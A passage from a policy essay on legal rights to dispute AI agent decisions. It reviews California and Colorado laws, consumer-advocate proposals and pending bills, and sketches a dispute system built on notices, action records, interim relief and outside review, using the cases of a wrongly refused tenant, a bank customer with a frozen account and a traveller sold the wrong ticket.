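From 1 January 2027, a California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers move from a chatbot to a person. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule a call within one business day. It must also try to keep total waiting time under an hour. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building these handoffs into their customer service software, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

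The law guarantees at most a conversation with an employee. The company doesn't have to give that employee access to the agent's record or the power to reverse anything, and it doesn't have to reconsider its decision. If the bank customer lived in California, he might quickly reach someone who could only read him the message he had already received.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts credit bureaus entirely, and hospitals for communications about care and billing. It also doesn't cover free services or services with a free option, which leaves out many social media accounts.

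### Matching the reviewer to the dispute

An AI reviewer suits disputes that can be settled by comparing reliable records, especially if a mistaken approval would do little harm or be easy to undo. A person should take over when the AI would reject the dispute, because the harmed person suffers if the rejection is wrong. Companies would still have to check some automatic approvals, since dishonest people will learn what the AI accepts.

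| Dispute | Suitable reviewer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's signed instruction specifies Friday, and the ticket is for Saturday | AI | The two records plainly conflict |
| The traveller's instruction was ambiguous | A person | Someone has to judge what she reasonably meant |
| The eviction record has a different date of birth from the tenant's | AI to grant the dispute, a person to reject it | A clear mismatch is easy to check, but records can be incomplete |
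| The bank customer sends an invoice for his unusual payment | AI to release his regular rent payment at once, a person to assess the builder's payment the same day | A thief could forge an invoice |
| The bank can't legally disclose its grounds | A person outside the bank who can see the evidence | The customer can't argue against evidence he can't see |
| An applicant says the agent discriminates | A person with authority over the system, using AI to rerun many cases | One file rarely reveals a pattern |
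| Two firms disagree about a construction bill and rely only on documents | AI to draft the decision, a human arbitrator to make it | Both sides can check the AI's summary of their case |

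## What would a workable right to dispute AI agent decisions contain?

A workable right would give an affected person a notice with an action number and require one organisation to answer any dispute. That organisation would have to keep its records, prove its case from them, limit the harm during the dispute and send corrections wherever it sent the error. If it rejected the dispute, the person could go to an outside reviewer. Most of these parts already exist in the law on credit, payments or online platforms.

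### A notice with an action number

The tenant can't ask about a search she doesn't know happened. A deployer whose agent refuses someone, restricts an account or spends money should therefore send the person affected a message stating what the agent did, which facts it relied on and where to object. The message should include an action number that identifies the action in the deployer's action record. The person could also quote it to a bank, a regulator or a court.

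Colorado's new law comes fairly close. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must describe the tool's role within 30 days and offer a simple way to request its name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. But 30 days is too long for someone looking for a flat, and "public court records" wouldn't tell the tenant that one of those records is a stranger's. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on the state's draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for reasons specific to each decision.

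These notices would cost little once software filled them in. The greater risk is that people stop reading them if every step produces one, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to book one trip. One notice for each outcome would be enough. Even then, a job candidate skipped by a recruiter's agent wouldn't get a notice, because there would be no decision to report. A public page where people could ask whether an agent had assessed them would help only those who already suspected it.

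### One organisation that answers first

The deployer should answer the dispute, because it chose the agent and is usually the only firm the person can identify. It would settle it and pay any compensation, then recover what it could from its suppliers. If the tenant lost $1,000, and the letting company was 30% at fault and its software supplier 70%, the letting company would pay her $1,000 and claim $700 from the supplier.

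In discrimination cases, Colorado's law instead requires courts to divide fault between deployers and developers, and it doesn't itself make either of them responsible for the whole loss. If each firm owed only its own share and the supplier was bankrupt, the tenant would get $300.

Small deployers could fairly object to paying first, since a landlord with ten flats can't inspect a large language model or make its developer pay. Colorado partly addresses this by requiring developers to give deployers the information they need for their notices. The state's draft rules would also extend obligations to "midstream" developers, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

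Surety bonds, which are guarantees that cover customers' losses, could help compensate people who are harmed. At the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, one attendee suggested that states license AI providers and require these bonds. Others worried about the burden on new companies, since getting licences to transmit money in 49 states can cost $1 million and take two years. A state could require the bond without the other licensing requirements.

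For the traveller, the deployer is the company that offers the shopping agent. If she complains to her bank first, the bank should have to pass her complaint on to that company within a few days, much as companies that resell credit reports must pass disputes to the bureau.

### A minimum period for keeping records

Colorado's three-year rule covers only records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The law mentions version numbers and the tool's change logs, but it doesn't expressly require a copy of what the tool read. The letting company might therefore keep proof that it sent a notice but delete the court page that its AI agent matched to the tenant.

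A better rule would require the action record to include the instructions, the material the agent read, its actions, the permission for them and the exact model version. Thornhill's comment would add a record of what human reviewers actually considered.

Storing text is cheap, but hackers can steal stored records. NCLC wants both stronger dispute rights and limits on how long companies keep people's data. These aims are compatible if a deployer may use the record only for disputes and audits, and must delete it when the retention period ends unless a dispute is still open.

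### Proof from whoever holds the record

The person should only have to show a serious possibility of error. The deployer should then have to justify the action from its record, and it should lose if the record is missing or doesn't explain the result. Colorado may be moving in this direction. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, reads the draft rules to mean that a deployer that can't give the principal reasons for an adverse result hasn't met its disclosure duty. The state held a hearing on the draft on 26 October, according to the schedule in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), and its attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

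This rule would sometimes let dishonest people win disputes against honest companies. A thief could dispute a freeze, hoping the bank had lost the log. What a person wins by default should therefore depend on who else could be harmed. The traveller could get a refund, because only the provider's money is at stake. The tenant should get a fresh decision instead of automatic approval, and the bank customer should get a prompt check of his identity and payment.

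### Limiting the harm while a dispute runs

NCLC's proposal for frozen accounts might not need a new statute. It argues that a bank that blocks a payment by freezing an account has made an error under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act: "an incorrect transfer of zero instead of the requested amount". A customer's failed rent payment, for example, would then trigger an investigation under the Act's deadlines. Banks and payment apps seem to believe the Act doesn't apply here, and NCLC accepts that cheques and bank-to-bank wire transfers often fall outside it. The CFPB could settle part of the argument through guidance or a new rule.

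Even so, the Act's usual 10 business days would be too slow for a rent payment. During a dispute, the bank should let regular payments to established recipients go through and hold only the rest.

Few alerts lead banks to file a suspicious activity report. That is a good reason not to freeze a whole account because of one alert, even though banks will object that a thief can drain an account quickly. NCLC cites a Bank Policy Institute study in which a group of large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 reports, or about 4%. Law enforcement responded to a median of 4% of those reports. The institute, which represents banks, concluded that 90% to 95% of the people reported were likely innocent. That conclusion is too strong, because a lack of response from law enforcement doesn't prove innocence.

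Mistaken account freezes can affect many people, who may wait years for compensation. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016, relying largely on an automated fraud detection system. That averages less than $160 per person.

NCLC also wants regulators to confirm that a bank may describe the activity that worried it, as long as it doesn't reveal whether it filed a suspicious activity report. The customer could then answer the bank's concern, and the bank would have less reason to send everyone the same vague letter.

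For purchases, the agent's provider could credit the customer with the disputed amount until it decides the dispute. If it received 1,000 disputes of $620 each, 100 of them were false, and it never recovered the money from half of those, it would lose $31,000, or $31 per dispute. A provider could reasonably refuse the credit to someone who had already made several false claims.

A lost flat is harder to restore. Before refusing the tenant, the letting company could send her its agent's findings, as employers must do with consumer reports, and hold the flat for two days. If the rent is $1,500 a month, the hold would cost the company about $100. It would also delay the next applicant, so it has to be short. If the company had already let the flat to someone else, it could offer her the next comparable one or pay compensation.

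### Corrections that follow the error

When a deployer accepts that a fact was wrong, it should send a correction to every known recipient of that fact from the previous six months, the usual period in credit law. The deployer would need to log where its agent sends information, which is easier than reconstructing the list later. Some copies in other agents' notes will still go uncorrected. Sending corrections can also reveal that someone was in a dispute, so the message should contain only the corrected fact.

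A workable right would also make the deployer recalculate or delete any conclusion that depended on the false fact. Colorado's correction right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. Under that rule, if the letting company's agent had saved a note calling the tenant "high risk" because of the false eviction record, the company could delete the record and keep the note.

No list of recipients would stop another landlord's agent from finding the same court record and making the same match. The letting company should therefore give the tenant a signed statement that the eviction isn't hers, which she could attach to later applications. Having to do this is unfair to her, but it's better than proving the same thing from scratch every time.

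### Outside review

Colorado defines human review well. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. But the deployer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a landlord could argue that it isn't reasonable to pay someone to reconsider applications for a cheap flat.

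Another new law, California's SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), covers what the reviewer looks at. From 1 July 2027, it will stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. If an employer relies primarily on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the result using other information, such as managers' evaluations and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). This partly addresses a concern raised in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) about whether a person is really deciding anything if they only check a machine's conclusion against the machine's own numbers. The worker also gets written notice, a description of the data used and a person to contact, but the reviewer still works for the employer.

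An outside body should therefore hear serious disputes that the deployer has rejected. The deployer would pay the fee and be bound by the decision up to a set amount, whereas decisions by the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies for online platforms are not binding. Deployers would object to paying even when they win, so the body should be able to dismiss hopeless claims early and charge only a small fee for them. It should also assign reviewers in rotation, because deployers would favour lenient ones if they could choose.

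### Matching the duties to the stakes

How much a deployer has to do should depend on how much the person stands to lose, how hard the action is to undo, and whether it affects something they can't go without. A dispute over a $12 shirt, for example, doesn't need a hearing. One possible scale is below. Its time limits are untested judgement calls.

| | Small and easy to undo | Costly or hard to undo | Threatens a home, a job or access to money |
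|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An agent orders the wrong shirt | An agent buys a non-refundable ticket | An agent refuses a flat or freezes an account |
| Notice | Action number on the receipt | Message the same day | Message before the action, or immediately after it if waiting would be dangerous |
| Full record kept for | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| During the dispute | No change | Provisional credit | A short hold, or essential payments go through |
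| Answer due | 10 business days | 5 business days | 2 business days |
| Outside review | A regulator checks a sample | On request, using documents | On request, with an urgent track |

A deployer might try to stay in the lowest category by splitting one large harm into many small ones. The category should therefore depend on the total harm an agent causes the same person over, say, 30 days.

Lawmakers sometimes decide which companies to cover by their size instead of the stakes of their decisions. California's rules on automated decisions cover businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, and smaller ones that handle or sell a lot of personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Colorado's approach seems better for housing, because a small landlord can deprive someone of a home as easily as a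 large one can. A small landlord could pay its software supplier to handle the notices and records.

### The tenant, the bank customer and the traveller

The tenant would receive the agent's findings while the flat was still available. She could point out that she never lived at the address on the eviction record, and the letting company would have to prove that the record was hers. The company couldn't, so a person would decide her application again without the record. She might still lose the flat to someone with a better rental history, because the right only guarantees her a fair decision.

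The bank customer would get a message about the freeze, his rent would go through, and a person at the bank would look at his builder's invoice within two days. This part of the design would need the most legal change. Colorado's law excludes activities related to fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, so it probably wouldn't help him. Lawmakers could replace that exemption with a narrower one that protects the bank's detection methods but still gives him a review. If the law barred the bank from telling him its reasons, he would have to rely on an outside reviewer who could see them.

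The traveller's provider would have to show that she had authorised a $620 ticket for Saturday. If its record showed that she had asked for something else, it would owe her a refund, whatever Regulation E allowed her bank to do. This design fails if she built the agent herself from free software. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper points out that there may then be no other company to claim against.

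### A bystander with no contract

The bank customer's landlord has no right to see his tenant's account. If the bank told him the reasons for the freeze, it would reveal that it had suspected his tenant of fraud. A bystander should therefore have a narrower right to an answer, to the reversal of any effect on them that the deployer can still undo, and to compensation for a direct loss up to a fixed limit. The customer could give the landlord the action number so that the bank can find the case.

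Companies will worry about how far such claims could extend. The landlord's mortgage payment might fail because the rent was late, giving his lender a complaint too. The law could limit claims to the first person the action directly affected, which would include the landlord but not his lender. The landlord would probably receive his rent a few days late and perhaps a refund of a bank charge.

Other bystanders are easier to find. If the traveller's agent had booked the wrong ticket for a friend, the friend's name would be in the record and the provider could notify her. But the design can't help someone who never learns that an agent acted and isn't named in any record.

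### Would testing protect people better?

Some scholars think individual rights place too much of the burden on the people who hold them. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people explanations they mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use. They saw more promise in requiring companies to do things such as assess a system's risks before using it, design it to protect people, and obtain certification.

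Consumer Reports describes a CV-screening program that identified having played lacrosse at school and being called Jared as the two best predictors of doing a job well. A rejected applicant named Susan would find no error in her file and couldn't see that the program favoured Jareds. Someone testing the program could find this before it rejected anybody.

But testing can't replace disputes, because an agent can pass a good test and still harm many people. A tester might well approve a screening agent that matches 99.5% of applicants to the right records. If landlords used it for 200,000 applications, it would get 1,000 wrong, and each of those applicants would need a way to dispute the error.

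Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They compare designs by whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and whether it provides only a procedure or also substantive rights. The design above leans towards precise rules. A company can comply with "two business days" without much thought, whereas "without undue delay" can be argued over in every case. But precise rules go out of date, so a regulator should be able to change the numbers without new legislation.

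Disputes and testing can also support each other. If the tenant proves that the agent matched her by name alone, the letting company should have to search its records for everyone else it refused on a name-only match and reopen their cases, whether or not they complained. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues for remedies like this, which correct the rules behind a decision as well as its outcome. Reopening all those cases would cost a company far more than one refund, so it might be tempted to settle quietly with the first person who complained. A settlement therefore shouldn't end the duty to search.

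Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its 2024 law, which imposed a duty of care, a risk management programme and impact assessments. The new law drops all three but keeps notices and individual rights, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). This is close to the arrangement Edwards and Veale warned about, because it relies on harmed people to find the faults. Consumer Reports wants testing before release and at intervals afterwards, as well as explanation, correction and appeal.

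### The case for private network rules

The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that the industry consider writing its own rules for payments by AI agents, on the model of the card networks. Those networks promised customers more protection than the law requires because people who felt safe would use their cards more, and merchant fees pay for that protection. A network could bind AI developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks to one set of rules, and change the rules faster than Congress could amend a statute. Those who broke the rules could lose access to the network.

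One attendee at the association's symposium proposed a dispute system like the one in credit reporting. A person could ask for the data behind an agent's choice, and developers might have to disclose what went into their models. The association's paper lists this idea without adopting it and raises four problems: such disputes are slow, disclosure could expose trade secrets, agents may make a continuous series of payments instead of one clear decision, and answering everyone could be expensive. Several attendees thought it was too early for new laws, and only a minority wanted legislation.

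The design above deals with some of these problems. Its deadlines are shorter than credit law's, and it shows people the facts about themselves rather than the model. A person could dispute a whole task, such as "book my trip", instead of each payment within it. The design would still involve expense, and a company that runs a careless agent would bear most of it.

Payment network rules could help the traveller sooner than Congress will. A network could decide next month that a purchase outside a signed instruction counts as unauthorised. But these rules would not help a tenant rejected by a landlord, because no payment network connects the two. The paper itself warns that industry bodies may favour the companies that write the standards. The rules also work only if agents use the network, and a developer that disliked them could send payments another way.

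### Private lawsuits or public enforcement

NCLC wants Congress to allow private lawsuits over missing notices and to reject "safe harbours", which protect a company from liability if it follows approved practices. NCLC argues that if those practices work, a company that follows them will break the law less often and face fewer claims, so it doesn't need immunity. A careful company might reply that it will still make some mistakes and could face a ruinous class action. One compromise would allow lower punitive damages for a company that tests its systems well, but always require it to correct errors and refund losses.

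Consumer Reports would accept enforcement by state offices instead of private lawsuits, provided the offices had enough money. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The office has other consumer protection staff, but not enough to pursue every tenant's complaint.

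Lawsuits are too slow to save the tenant's flat, but they are useful when a company ignores the procedure altogether. A fixed payment for a missing notice would make such a case worth bringing, even if the person couldn't prove how much the lack of notice had harmed them.

### Bills that would create these rights

The strongest proposal in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356. It would require the FTC to write rules within two years for free and easy appeals to a human in areas such as housing, jobs and banking, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. People could also sue for $15,000 per violation or three times their loss, whichever was greater, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6356*. A tenant who lost $1,000 could therefore claim $15,000 for a single violation. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone who doesn't prove a loss can claim only $100 to $1,000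 for a wilful breach. The bill combines these individual rights with testing, through required annual assessments.

The Employer Handbook's *The No Robot Bosses Act* describes a bill that would do something similar for workers, through bias testing, annual audit disclosures and an appeal to a human reviewer. The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026*, a House bill, would let federal agencies write rules for automated systems likely to contribute to violations of the laws those agencies already enforce, but it would not give anyone a right to dispute a decision.

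| Proposal | Right to dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356 and a Senate version) | Human appeal and private lawsuits | In House committees as of September 2026, and in a Senate committee as of May |
| No Robot Bosses Act (H.R. 6371) | Notice, records and human appeal for workers | In a House committee as of May 2026 |
| Sectoral AI Governance Act (H.R. 9125) | None | Introduced 3 June 2026 and sent to two House committees |
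| Australia's Automated Decision-Making Bill | Explanations of automated government decisions | Introduced 7 September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Unclear for AI agents | The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB6356* (2025) lists 30 sponsors for the AI Civil Rights Act, all Democrats. ModernAction's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* showed no vote scheduled on the Senate version, and ModernAction's *No Robot Bosses Act* showed none on the workers' bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

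The Australian bill has better timing but a narrower scope. An independent member of parliament introduced it, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), and it covers only federal government bodies, not landlords or banks. Min reports in *The ADM moment* that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make significant decisions. But a general statement in a privacy policy wouldn't tell the tenant that an agent had refused her.

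The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act is mainly about manipulative and addictive design. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act can protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate the text, so they could add a right to dispute what an agent buys.
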